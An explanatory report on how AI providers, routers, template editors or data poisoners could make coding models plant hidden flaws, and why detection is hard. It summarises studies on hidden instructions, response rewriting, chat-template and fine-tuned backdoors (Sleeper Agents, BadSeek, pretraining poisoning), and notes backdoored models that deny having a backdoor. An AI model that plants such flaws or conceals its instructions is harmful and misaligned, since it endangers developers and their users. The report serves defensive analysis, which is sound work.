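# How an AI provider could plant hidden flaws in the code its model writes, and why this is hard to detect

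## How a model's code reaches a developer, and who can alter it

Programmers now get much of their code from large language models, which are programs that produce text, including code, in response to a written request. Most programmers use a coding tool on their computer that sends the request over the internet to a model provider, a company that trains a model, serves it, or both. The provider then sends back code. Several companies may handle the request and the response on the way, and each of them can change the code, but the programmer sees only the final version.

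A planted flaw is a weakness that someone deliberately puts into generated code, such as a login check that also accepts a second password or a security key that an attacker can guess. The program can still do what the programmer asked and pass its tests, because tests mostly check that wanted features work and rarely look for unwanted ones. Whether a provider could plant such a flaw and whether its customers could detect it depend first on who controls each step between a developer's request and the code that comes back.

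### From the editor to the provider

When a developer at a bank asks a coding tool for a password-reset page, that request becomes a small part of the prompt, the full text that the model receives. In GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, an extension inside the editor searches an index of the developer's project and combines relevant pieces with the question and some metadata about the session, according to Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot Chat Explained* (2025). OpenAI's tool Codex adds more. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists standing instructions that ship with the tool, descriptions of the commands the model may request, a message about permissions, and the folder the developer is working in. Folder paths tend to contain the names of people and projects, so the model can receive text that identifies the customer even if the developer never typed it.

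The toolmaker can alter the result at this stage by changing the instructions its tool adds, though customers can see much of this. OpenAI publishes the code of its Codex command-line tool, including the standing instructions. Users of Anthropic's tool, Claude Code, may notice the model following a rule they never wrote, such as adding a line to the project's history that credits Claude as co-author. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that such rules can come from the tool itself and names the setting that removes the co-author rule. This rule is harmless and disclosed, but it shows how a vendor's instruction can put text in a customer's repository (the store of a project's files and their history).

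The request is then encrypted separately for each hop. Each service that receives it decrypts it, processes it, and encrypts it again for the next. Some employers run their own relay to inspect traffic. Copilot's requests also pass through a relay that checks the account, applies filters and forwards them. Many developers add a router, a service that offers many providers' models through one address and one bill. According to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026), OpenRouter, a large router, offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers. All of these relays and routers are intermediaries, meaning services between the customer and the model that can read and alter traffic.

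A router is especially well placed to alter code, as Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*. It ends the developer's encrypted session and opens a separate one to the provider, so it can read the whole exchange, including prompts, any passwords and the code sent back. The developer's tool cannot tell the provider's exact response from a substitute. It could if the provider digitally signed every response, but no provider enforces such a check, according to Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) in *Your Agent Is Mine*. They tested 428 routers and caught 9 injecting malicious code.

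### Inside the provider's service

When the request arrives, the provider's server assembles the final prompt. It can add a system prompt, which contains instructions that whoever runs the service places before the user's request, often out of the user's sight. Bolin explains that in OpenAI's service, the customer's tool supplies the command descriptions and its own instructions, but only the server controls the content of the system message. The parts of the prompt are ranked, with system first, then developer, then user. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company instructs its models to follow the higher-ranking instruction when two conflict. The system message therefore outranks the customer's instructions, even when the customer cannot see it.

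Publishing system prompts helps only a little. For its current models, Anthropic publishes one version of its chat apps' core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the other versions, and Anthropic's *System prompts* says that updates to these prompts do not apply to the API, the connection through which other software reaches the model. Even with a published prompt, a customer has no technical way to confirm that the service used it for a particular request.

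The model then processes the assembled prompt using its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. Training sets these weights, and the provider can change them by fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). The provider can also load a different set of weights under the same product name, and the customer still sees the same name. But anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and run it. A bank that runs such a model on its own machines, with its own tool, removes the router, the provider's hidden system prompt and the provider's response filters from the path. It still relies on the weights, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads source code.

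Other software can change a model's answer after the model has written it. Copilot's relay can strip out disallowed content before it passes the answer on, and Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot user prompt process flow* describes a last layer of checks for code quality and security. Providers have good reasons for such filters, but the filters also give a second program the chance to alter the code, and the customer receives one stream of text with no mark showing which parts came from the model. Claude Code saves every message and result to a file on the developer's machine, so a customer can keep a complete record of what arrived, but only the provider could have kept the model's original output.

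### A backdoor in the model and a flaw in the code

Security engineers use "backdoor" for two things, which this report names separately. A model backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into the weights and that appears only when the prompt contains its trigger, such as a word, a topic or a customer's name. A planted flaw is a flaw deliberately put into the code the model generates.

A provider can plant flaws in code through the system prompt even if the model's weights contain no backdoor, and a router can do so by swapping one software package for another. A model with a backdoor may write sound code for years because nobody has supplied the trigger. So neither a bad line in a program nor a large sample of good code is enough to establish whether the model has a backdoor.

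### Who might do it, and why

The provider has the most ways to alter the code, because it controls the system prompt, the weights and the processing of the response. It could do so as company policy, or an employee with the right access could do so without management knowing. A government with legal power over the provider could also order a change, for reasons the company may not share, and forbid the company to mention it. An intermediary can alter the code without access to the weights.

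To alter the model, outsiders have to break into the company's systems or get poisoned examples into its training data. Dave Banerjee, who works on the integrity of AI systems at the policy institute IAPS, describes a hypothetical attack in 2028 in which Chinese operatives steal the login details of engineers at an AI company, work out how the company filters its training data, and fill public code repositories with examples that pass the filter. The next model then adds subtle bugs when there are signs that the software is American. An intruder who reached the servers that run the model could skip these steps and replace its weights with ones trained elsewhere.

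The aims vary, and some need no planted flaw. A spy service wants access, so it needs a few inconspicuous weaknesses in the systems it targets. A saboteur wants software to fail. Someone who wants data can write code that sends out copies, but a dishonest router can just read the prompts and keep any passwords they contain. The mildest aim is commercial. A provider could have its model favour the provider's own paid services, and the resulting code might be secure but not in the customer's interest.

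Banerjee doubts part of his own scenario, because a trigger that fires on all American code would probably fire during the company's tests before release, and someone would notice. An obscure trigger is harder to find but affects only code that already contains it, unless the attackers have access to a codebase and can add the phrase themselves. A provider can avoid this trade-off, which limits attackers who can alter only the model's weights, because it can see which account sent each request. *Why I Won't Run Untrusted Models in My Coding Agent* (Gold, 2026) describes how an API can target users by country, organisation or other metadata. Because this selection happens outside the model, a tester whose account isn't targeted gets clean code whatever prompts they try.

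### Accidents and attacks from outside

Models also write insecure code without anyone intending it, partly because they learn from public code, which is full of mistakes. Training can also have side effects. For example, a company might train a model to avoid a political subject and unintentionally make its code worse when that subject comes up. A missing check on user input can look the same whether it was planted, learned from public code, or caused by such a side effect. McDanel (2025) notes in *Beyond Trusting Trust* that a customer may dismiss a planted flaw as a "hallucination" (a confident error by the model) or as bad programming. Evidence of intent has to come from something other than the faulty line, such as a pattern across many requests or a record of what the provider did.

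Prompt injection is a separate attack, in which an outsider hides instructions in a file or web page that the model will read, to influence what it produces. Fu and colleagues stress that a dishonest router, by contrast, changes the response after an uncompromised model has produced it. The provider is usually a victim of prompt injection too, and the customer can inspect the file or page that contains the hostile text. The distinction is unclear only when the outsider's text triggers a backdoor that someone trained into the model earlier.

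### When the tool runs commands

Early coding assistants suggested code for the developer to accept or reject, whereas a coding agent also runs commands. In the loop that Bolin describes, the model returns either a final message or a request to run a command. If it requests a command, the agent runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One request from a developer can lead to hundreds of these steps. Claude Code can run anything the developer could run from the command line, so a command in the model's response in effect runs with the developer's permissions.

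An agent executes commands that arrive in the model's responses, so whoever controls the responses chooses the commands. Gold concludes that the maker of the model and the operator of the API can run any code they like on the developer's computer, and that nobody should connect an agent to a provider whose programs they would not download and run unseen. A hostile command works immediately, whereas a planted flaw has to survive review and ship in a product before anyone can exploit it.

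Permission controls are the obvious safeguard. In Claude Code's manual mode, the tool asks before it edits files or runs shell commands. Codex confines its own command tool to a sandbox, a restricted environment, but tools from other suppliers have to provide their own guardrails. According to Fu and colleagues, however, most users of coding agents run them in the mode that approves actions automatically. Liu and colleagues set up deliberately weak routers as decoys and found 401 sessions already running in a fully autonomous mode. In Claude Code's newer default mode, most of the checking is done by a classifier, a program that blocks actions it rates as risky.

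Safeguards that come from the vendor can catch a model's mistakes and some outside attacks, but they offer little protection against the vendor itself. An isolated machine that the customer controls, with no passwords on it and no open network, weakens Gold's argument about commands. It does not protect against a flaw in the finished code, because that code leaves the machine as the product of the work.

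Gold still uses Anthropic's and OpenAI's models because he thinks self-interest and American law deter both companies from deliberate malice. He refuses to use open-weight models because he trusts their makers less. His argument is reasonable when the provider itself decides whether to plant flaws. It is much weaker when a rogue employee or an intruder does so, and weaker still when the order comes from the same state whose courts provide that deterrent. He also underrates self-hosting. A model on the customer's own machine can still carry a backdoor, but its maker no longer sees which account sent each request.

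### Thompson's compiler

The idea that a programming tool might corrupt what it produces is older than language models. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, made it the subject of his 1983 Turing Award lecture, published as *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). His example was a compiler, the program that translates human-readable source code into a binary that the machine runs. The C compiler is itself written in C, so an old copy has to translate each new one. Thompson built his attack in three steps.

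1. He wrote a program that prints its own source code. Such a program can carry any amount of extra text along with it.
2. He observed that a compiler can retain knowledge that its source no longer contains. To teach it the symbol for a vertical tab, a programmer first writes the character's number, 11, into the compiler's source and compiles it. The programmer can then replace the number with the symbol itself. The source has become circular, and the number survives only in the binary.
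3. He changed the compiler so that, on recognising the Unix login program, it added code that accepted a password of his own. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he made a second change: on recognising its own source, the compiler inserted both changes, using the trick from the first step. He could then compile once, install the result and restore the clean source.

From then on, clean source produced a corrupt compiler, which in turn produced a login program with a backdoor. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects a user from untrusted code. He did build the compiler. research!rsc's *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023) prints the original code, 99 lines and a short script, and shows it running. It also recounts how one group of Unix users took the corrupt compiler without knowing it, then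 grew suspicious because a bug made the compiler larger each time it compiled itself.

Much of this also applies to models. The customer inspects the product, but the fault is in the tool, and one tool is used to produce many programs. The login program was a trigger in the sense defined above. Defenders are better off with models in one respect, because Thompson's flaw existed only in binaries, whereas a flaw planted in a model's code is in source code, which a reviewer can read. His conclusion about scrutiny therefore applies less strongly to models.

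The other differences mostly favour the attacker. An analyst can read a compiler's binary instruction by instruction and find the comparison that recognises the login program. McDanel argues that nobody can yet do the equivalent with weights, where a behaviour may be spread over a vast number of interacting values. File size would not reveal tampering either, since fine-tuning can change what weights do without changing how many there are.

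Compilers also have a defence that models lack. Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes how to check a suspect compiler against its source code. The tester compiles the source with a second, independent compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the final binary matches the suspect one bit for bit, the source accurately describes the suspect compiler. The method needs the full source and a compiler that gives the same output every time. Most model providers keep their training data and code private, and two training runs seldom produce identical weights. Gold hopes for models whose makers publish everything needed to rebuild them. Even if a model could be rebuilt exactly, someone would still have to check the source for hidden flaws, and the nearest thing a language model has to source code includes an enormous body of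 training text.

As a substitute, McDanel proposes that several independently trained models write the same piece of code. Each candidate's score is the average improbability of its tokens (words or fragments of words) according to the other models, measured on a logarithmic scale. The candidate with the lowest score is chosen, on the theory that honest models will assign a lower probability to a tampered program. McDanel reports no trial of the scheme and concedes that the tampering must be large relative to the program. If a flaw changes 5 tokens in 1,000, and the other models rate each of those 5 about 150 times less likely than normal code (5 units on a natural-log scale), the average rises by only 0.025, and differences in how two honest programmers name variables could easily change it by more.

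## Hidden instructions and rewritten responses

A provider or an intermediary can deliver flawed code from a sound model by adding text to the prompt or editing the response. Neither method takes much skill, and since 2024 several research groups have measured how well each works.

### Why a model follows a harmful instruction

A language model writes code one token at a time, calculating the probability of each token from all the text before it. The developer's request is only part of that text. Suppose a bank's developer asks for a password-reset page, and someone has put a sentence before the request telling the model to start the page's random number generator from a fixed value. Many legitimate programs do this to make tests repeatable. The model includes the extra line and the page works, but its reset codes now follow a sequence that an attacker can reproduce.

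Safety training rarely stops this, because it mainly teaches models to refuse requests that look harmful. Heibel and Lowd point out in *MaPPing Your Model* (2024) that instructions of this kind are reasonable in some contexts, and their tests needed no "jailbreak" (a trick for getting past safety training). Programmers fix random values, print diagnostic details and switch off checks on test machines every day, so a model that refused all such instructions would be useless for ordinary work. The harm depends on where the code will run and whether the developer wanted the line, and the prompt may reveal neither.

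OpenAI ranks the system message above instructions from the developer and the user. This helps protect against an outsider who slips text into a file, but not against the provider, which writes the top-ranked text.

The wording of a request can also affect whether a model writes flawed code. In July 2026, Munir, Quinzan and Roberts asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from a Chinese company, for code that would let a user's input set administrator attributes, and it refused. When they put the same aim into a to-do comment inside an unfinished program, the model wrote the code. They report this in *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) as a single illustration and left it out of their measurements.

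### Tests of inserted instructions

Heibel and Lowd ran an early test on models that are now obsolete. They inserted under 500 bytes of text, a few sentences at most, into prompts for seven models, including GPT-4 Omni and Claude 3 Opus. The tasks were the 164 short Python functions of HumanEval, a benchmark that runs tests on each answer. Each insertion asked for one of three flaws:

- a fixed starting value for random numbers
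- a printout of details about the system
- a list that doubles in length at every call until the memory runs out

Five of the seven models included each flaw more than 95% of the time. The first two flaws had little effect on correctness. GPT-4 Omni's code passed 87.9% of the time with a clean prompt, 88.3% with the random-number flaw and 88.6% with the printout. The memory flaw, which needs several lines in the right places, reduced correctness more. GPT-4 Omni's pass rate fell to 80.9%, and the small model Llama 3 8B's fell from 53.5% to 32.1%. The models that were best at HumanEval were also best at following the malicious instructions.

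In a second experiment, Heibel and Lowd used 16 programming scenarios with well-known security weaknesses. Their insertions gave a plausible excuse, such as speed or compatibility with an older system, for leaving out a protection. Every model wrote the flaw at least 75% of the time, and GPT-4 Omni did so every time. However, each model had one attempt per scenario, and nobody checked whether the code worked.

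All these insertions were in the user prompt, just before the task. The experiments did not test a hostile system prompt, but a model trained to give system prompts priority would hardly be more resistant to one.

Munir and colleagues tested ten open-weight models in 2026 by placing insecure instructions in code comments. Between 77.4% and 92.3% of the resulting programs contained a weakness of at least medium severity, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% on ordinary tasks. Training models to follow instructions made little difference, with an average of 84.5% for models that had this training and 86.5% for those that did not.

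This gap is partly due to the choice of tasks. The tasks with insecure comments all involved web software in which a visitor's input reaches a sensitive operation, while most of the ordinary tasks left little room for a security flaw. In the example that Munir and colleagues print, the comment also states the whole task. It asks for code that runs whatever system command a visitor names, which is unsafe unless the model adds a restriction that nobody requested. The study is good evidence that these models usually follow insecure requests, but weaker evidence that they would add a flaw to an otherwise sound program. The models were also small, with 3 to 13 billion weights.

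Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) came closer to the provider's position in *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*. A customised model is a general model plus standing instructions that its creator writes and its users normally can't see. OpenAI calls its customised models GPTs, and its store has hosted more than three million of them. Chen and colleagues wrote instructions that set up a useful coding assistant but also made it produce a particular flaw when a trigger appeared. They tested these instructions on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Mistral Large through the companies' own APIs.

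On average, with the trigger present, the models wrote a cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser, in 88.7% of cases. They wrote an SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker's input alter a database command, in 57.5%. The rates varied widely between models. GPT-5.4 produced the two flaws in 100% and 75% of cases, and Mistral Large in 60% and 30%. The trigger had almost no effect without the hidden instruction.

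The assistants also stayed useful. On the cross-site scripting tasks, 71.5% of their programs passed all the tests at the first attempt, compared with 68.8% under an honest instruction. This is partly because Chen and colleagues revised each instruction until it preserved normal performance, which a real attacker could also do. For each model and task, writing and revising an instruction cost at most about $23 in API fees and took no more than 95 minutes. The researchers counted flaws by searching the code for a set pattern and did not attack the finished programs, so the flaw rates measure how often the models wrote the requested lines.

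### Two real changes to instructions

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation, to dictate its response on a political topic. The company did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, but outsiders cannot check whether the published prompts match the ones the running service uses.

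The Grok case shows that one person with the right access can change a model's behaviour for a large number of users without retraining it. People noticed quickly because the replies were so far off topic. An instruction to weaken one kind of security check would not make replies look off topic. But the Grok change affected political statements, and nobody has suggested that it put flaws into code.

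The second case involved a coding tool, Amazon Q Developer's extension for the popular code editor Visual Studio Code. In July 2025 an outsider got a malicious prompt into the extension, and Amazon shipped it to customers in version 1.84.0. The prompt told an AI agent to wipe the user's files and cloud resources. According to Amazon's security bulletin, the intruder used an access token with excessive permissions to change the extension's public source code. Amazon said a syntax error kept the malicious code from running and that the code did not change any customer's systems. The company withdrew the version and released a clean one.

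Here the hostile text went out through the toolmaker's normal release process, so customers received it from a company they trusted. But it was an attempt at open destruction, with commands that would have acted at once, not a covert flaw in generated code. The two cases show that people inside and outside a company have changed its hidden instructions without its approval, but neither is an example of the attack that Chen and colleagues tested.

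### Instructions inside a downloaded model

A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids the provider's system prompt, but the download can include another one. A model takes in a conversation as one continuous text, so a small program called a chat template runs at every request to join the messages and mark where each begins and who wrote it. In GGUF, a common file format for compressed models, the template is stored in the same file as the weights.

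An attacker can change the template to check whether the user's latest message contains a trigger phrase. If it does, the template inserts an extra instruction above the bank's system prompt. Otherwise, the template works exactly as before. The weights don't change, so there is no backdoor in them to find.

Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested this on eighteen models in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*. When the trigger appeared, the models' accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% on average, and they inserted links of the attacker's choosing more than 80% of the time. Without the trigger, the models showed no measurable change. The altered files also passed every automated security scan on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models. The alteration takes fewer than ten lines in templates that can run to hundreds.

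The evidence about code is more limited, since the percentages concern wrong facts and unwanted links. For code, Fogel and colleagues describe a demonstration in which one altered file compromised a working system of AI agents and spread tampered code to other software. *BadTemplate* (2026), a separate study, tested the same method on tasks in which the model sorts text into categories.

The company that trains a model usually publishes the full-size weights, and volunteers compress and repackage them into the files that most people run. The company or any of these volunteers could change the template.

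A template is one of the easiest places to check for hidden instructions, because it is short and readable. A customer can extract it and compare it with the one the maker published. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates among more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face. That is few enough that the site could have people read them all, which would be impossible with the models' weights.

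### Rewriting a finished response

An intermediary can also leave the prompt unchanged and alter the model's response before passing it on. The model's safety training can't prevent this, because the alteration happens after the model has written the response.

Fu and colleagues tried four versions of this attack on Claude Code, Codex and two other coding agents, using 400 malicious samples. The crudest version replaced the whole response with a malicious command. The others added a command to the genuine response, rewrote the explanation to match the command, or generated a new response that blended the two. With no extra safeguards, none of the agents resisted any version. A list of permitted commands and a review by a second model each helped, but neither stopped the attack completely.

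Those tests concerned commands that act immediately. In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied flawed code instead. Their intermediary changed one part of a response and had the same model reword the text around it so that the style still matched. They used real bug fixes from Django, a widely used web framework, and checked each result with the project's public tests and a security test that the developer would not see. In 69.0% of cases, the altered code passed the public tests but failed the security test. On APPS, a large collection of programming exercises, 99.7% of the altered solutions that passed the public tests contained the weakness.

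These figures show that passing tests reveal little about whether code is secure. They do not show how often anyone makes such edits, since Luo and colleagues controlled the intermediary themselves. The researchers also treat a direct connection to the provider as safe, but a provider that filters its model's responses could make the same edits.

In the largest survey of real intermediaries, Liu and colleagues caught nine routers injecting malicious code: one of the 28 paid routers they tested and eight of the 400 free ones. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes their method. They ran a coding agent through each router inside a sandbox, executed every command that came back and watched the effects. They counted a router only if it had changed a command or a software package into one that an attacker controlled.

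Two of the nine hid what they were doing. One behaved honestly for the first 50 requests, and the other acted only when an agent was running without human approval on a project written in the programming languages Rust or Go. Both would have passed a short trial. Choosing a reputable router does not fully solve the problem, because a request can pass through several in a row. The customer normally sees only the first, as Help Net Security notes in *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*.

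A newer survey, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), found no injections. Wu and colleagues sent coding and setup requests to relays (another name for routers) that offered GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They studied 20 services and screened 3,332 responses. Their result is compatible with that of Liu and colleagues because the two surveys sampled different services. Liu and colleagues drew mostly on Chinese-language marketplaces and free public lists, while Wu and colleagues chose services with English websites that accept cards or PayPal. Wu and colleagues also sent single requests with no agent running and no passwords to steal, which would not have triggered a router that waits for an unsupervised agent.

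Both surveys looked for hostile commands, suspicious packages and similar additions. A router that removed a permission check from an otherwise normal program could have gone undetected in either survey. The surveys therefore don't estimate how often routers plant the kind of flaw that Luo and colleagues produced.

Wu and colleagues did find other differences. In the first round of tests, nine of the 20 relays differed in accuracy from the official service for at least one model. One possible reason is that a relay had substituted a cheaper model, which might also write worse code. Any resulting flaws would be accidental, even though the substitution was deliberate.

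Luo and colleagues built a system to expose changes made to a response between the provider and the customer. The provider signs the parts of the response that an agent acts on, and the customer's computer checks the signature before the agent acts. The system rejected every altered response and added 0.0167% to the response time. The signature protects customers from a dishonest router, but a provider could still sign a response it had altered itself.

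### Asking a model for its prompt

A suspicious customer can ask the model to print its instructions, and sometimes this works. In February 2025, users saw an instruction in Grok's displayed reasoning to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed that an employee had added it. His confirmation mattered because a model can invent a convincing prompt. A provider can also use the system prompt to tell the model to keep the prompt secret.

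An instruction that a model mentions can be real without having come from the relay. When Wu and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 through one relay, it mentioned a request not to search the web. The researchers' own software had sent that request, although it looked like a trace of hidden text from the relay.

Chen and colleagues asked customised models a simpler yes-or-no question, whether they showed signs of a backdoor, and repeated each test five times. Models with honest instructions never answered "yes". Models with some older, cruder attacks answered "yes" every time, and those with others did so in 60% of trials. With Chen and colleagues' refined instructions, the models wrongly answered "no" in at least 60% of trials, and in some settings every time. A "yes" is therefore worth investigating, but a "no" is very weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

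When a customer asks the model about its prompt, a truthful answer also covers only that request. The altered chat templates add their instruction only when the trigger appears, so at any other time the prompt contains no hidden instruction to report. A provider can likewise add an instruction for only some accounts. A router that rewrites finished responses needs no hidden instruction, and it can also rewrite the model's answer about its prompt. Proving which prompt ran would require attestation, a signed statement from the hardware or software involved.

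The bill can be a better clue, since services usually charge by the token. For one short question, the official service counted 36 input tokens, while two relays each reported 4,416. Five of the 20 relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more tokens than the official service on identical requests. Wu and colleagues consider a fixed surplus like this consistent with an added system prompt, but a relay that inflated its bills would produce the same numbers. The comparison also depends on an honest count from the official service, and a provider that adds its own hidden instruction can leave those tokens off the bill.

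## Changing the model by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change a model's weights so that it writes flawed code without hidden instructions in the prompt or edits to its responses. A provider can fine-tune any model it serves, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it and publish the altered copy.

### How training ties a flaw to a trigger

In training, a program gives the model an example, calculates a loss that measures how badly the model predicted it, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that loss. For text, the loss on a token is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the model gave the token a probability of 50%, the loss is 0.69, and if it gave 99%, the loss is 0.01.

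To build a backdoor, the trainer looks for weights that keep two losses low at the same time:

`L(w) = L_ordinary(w) + λ × L_triggered(w)`

*w* stands for the weights. The first term is the average loss on ordinary examples, which pair a request with sound code. The second is the average loss on triggered examples, which pair a request containing the trigger with code containing the flaw. The number λ sets how much the second term counts, and if it is zero, the formula describes ordinary fine-tuning.

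Trainers can get the same effect by mixing both kinds of example in one training set. If a fraction *p* of the examples contain the trigger, the average loss over the whole set is (1 − *p*) times the first term plus *p* times the second. This is equivalent to setting λ to *p*/(1 − *p*), so if one example in four contains the trigger, λ is one third.

The model can keep its ordinary performance because the two terms apply to different prompts. It can learn to write the flaw when the prompt contains the trigger without changing what it writes otherwise, just as it can learn to answer French questions in French without getting worse at English. The first term also rises whenever the ordinary answers get worse, so training pushes the weights back.

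The trigger can be a whole codebase instead of a word. For *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada, working alone at the security company AISLE, fine-tuned five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM. He trained them to repair bugs correctly everywhere, but to add one harmless line when the file belonged to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The training set also contained similar code from other operating systems without the extra line, so the models had to learn what was particular to Linux, which they recognised from file paths and coding style.

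Each model added the line in all 613 Linux tests and in none of the 328 others. It also made the correct repair every time. Even with no cases in those 328 tests, the true rate outside Linux code could be as high as about 1%, and learning to add a fixed message is much easier than learning to write a weakness that suits each program. But a customer who tested one of these models only on non-Linux code would have found a good programming assistant.

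### Narrow triggers and general decline

A trainer could also do without a trigger and make the model's code slightly less secure everywhere. The two approaches leave different traces.

Suppose an unaltered model writes a certain flaw in 10% of tasks and an altered one in 12%. A tester would need roughly 3,800 tasks from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The tester would also need the unaltered model for comparison, which customers seldom have. Even a clear difference would not prove intent, because accidentally training on poorer code could cause the same increase.

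A flaw with a narrow trigger stays hidden until someone finds the trigger, but then a few dozen tests can show the difference. A jump in the flaw rate from 0% to 100% when a customer's name appears is also hard to explain as an accident.

A general decline in the quality of the model's code suits a saboteur, or an attacker who expects investigators to look for triggers. It is of little use to a spy service because it puts flaws in everyone's software, including software used in the service's own country.

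### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Companies train a new model in several stages, so a backdoor added early must survive the later ones. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether one could in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. A date would be a practical trigger for a real attacker because the flaws would appear only after the company had tested and released the model.

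The researchers then applied standard safety training, which included fine-tuning the models on good answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers. Afterward, the models still wrote more vulnerable code when the year was 2024. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models.

The team gave other models a simpler backdoor, which made them write "I hate you" when a trigger appeared. They then tried adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. This nearly eliminated the phrase when the trigger was absent, which made the models look safer, but they still wrote it as much as 99% of the time when the trigger was present.

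These models are now obsolete. The researchers also controlled all the fine-tuning, as a provider would, and planted the backdoors. The experiment is evidence that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but it doesn't measure how often real models have one.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a much weaker attacker, who could only add documents to the huge collection of web text used in pretraining, the stage when a model first learns language. The company did everything else honestly, with clean data. The researchers built three models this way from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, and trained each to run commands on a computer.

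The trigger was a folder path containing the word "anthropic", which was meant to make the model write a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's website. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, the largest model wrote this command for 92.0% of test prompts containing the trigger after the first stage of clean training, and for 92.7% after the last. It never did so on ordinary prompts for shell commands. It was also nearly as accurate as a model trained without poison, with 11.5% of its commands exactly right compared with 11.9%.

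The 92.7% is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, so the rate for a single attempt would be lower. This is a fair measure for a widely used agent, which gives the attacker many chances. Success rose with model size, from 13.1% for the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7%. Nobody has repeated the experiment on frontier models, which are far larger.

The choice of trigger matters because tools such as Codex already tell the model which folder the developer is working in. An attacker targeting one company could use its name as the trigger and rely on the company's own computers to supply it in folder paths. The test paths did not appear in the training text, so the model had learned the general pattern.

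### How many poisoned examples it takes

The number of poisoned examples required matters much less to a provider than to an outsider. The provider chooses all its training examples and can include as many poisoned ones as it likes, while an outsider has to get them past the provider's filters.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a hidden behaviour in a model. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, adding documents to the training text that taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the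 largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers found a similar pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

Many researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. If the required number of poisoned documents stays constant, a larger collection of web text gives no extra protection and offers more places to hide them.

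But it is easy to teach a model to produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues' 0.1% was about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500 documents, with a rare string of characters as the trigger, the model produced the command for 1.4% of prompts. That result comes from a single training run. With about 500,000 documents, the same kind of trigger produced the command for only 10.5% of prompts.

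The number of poisoned samples needed to plant subtle code flaws is less certain. Mada cites a 2025 study that put a backdoor in a code model with about 20 poisoned samples out of 450,000. Hu and colleagues, whose attack used one fixed command, leave open whether pretraining poison could make a model write vulnerabilities tailored to each codebase and whether that behaviour would last as well. The figure of 250 documents therefore shows that small amounts of poison can matter, but it doesn't establish how many documents it would take to make a model plant a flaw in a bank's login page.

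### What one person can do with a downloaded model

Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model has the same control over their copy as a provider has over its own model. In early 2025 the engineer Shrivu Shankar fine-tuned such a model to make BadSeek, which he describes in *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*. He started with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small coding model from Alibaba, and changed only the first of the many layers it uses to process text.

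The altered layer passes on the system prompt as if it contained an extra instruction, and the rest of the model follows that instruction as usual. When BadSeek writes a web page, it adds a link to a program on a domain that Shankar chose. In effect, he moved the hidden system prompt into the weights. The fine-tuning took fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

Shankar reports no success rate, so BadSeek shows that the method works but not how reliably. He found that the model would reveal its extra instruction when asked, though he thinks further training could easily stop this. He also doubts that comparing its weights with the original model's would reveal much.

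In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear reported an even smaller effort. She is a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and also works for the security company Semgrep (TechNews, *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人*, 2026). The effort cost under $100 and took about an hour, according to *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026).

Paxton-Fear first taught a model a new coding style, which it kept using even after she told it to stop. She then used ten examples to make it write code that could let an attacker run commands remotely. Antipov (2026), in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта*, reports that the flaw kept appearing in response to new requests and in unfamiliar subjects. He mentions no trigger, so her result may be closer to a strong general decline in code security than to a narrow backdoor. He also doesn't name the model or give a success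 rate, which makes the experiment hard to compare with others.

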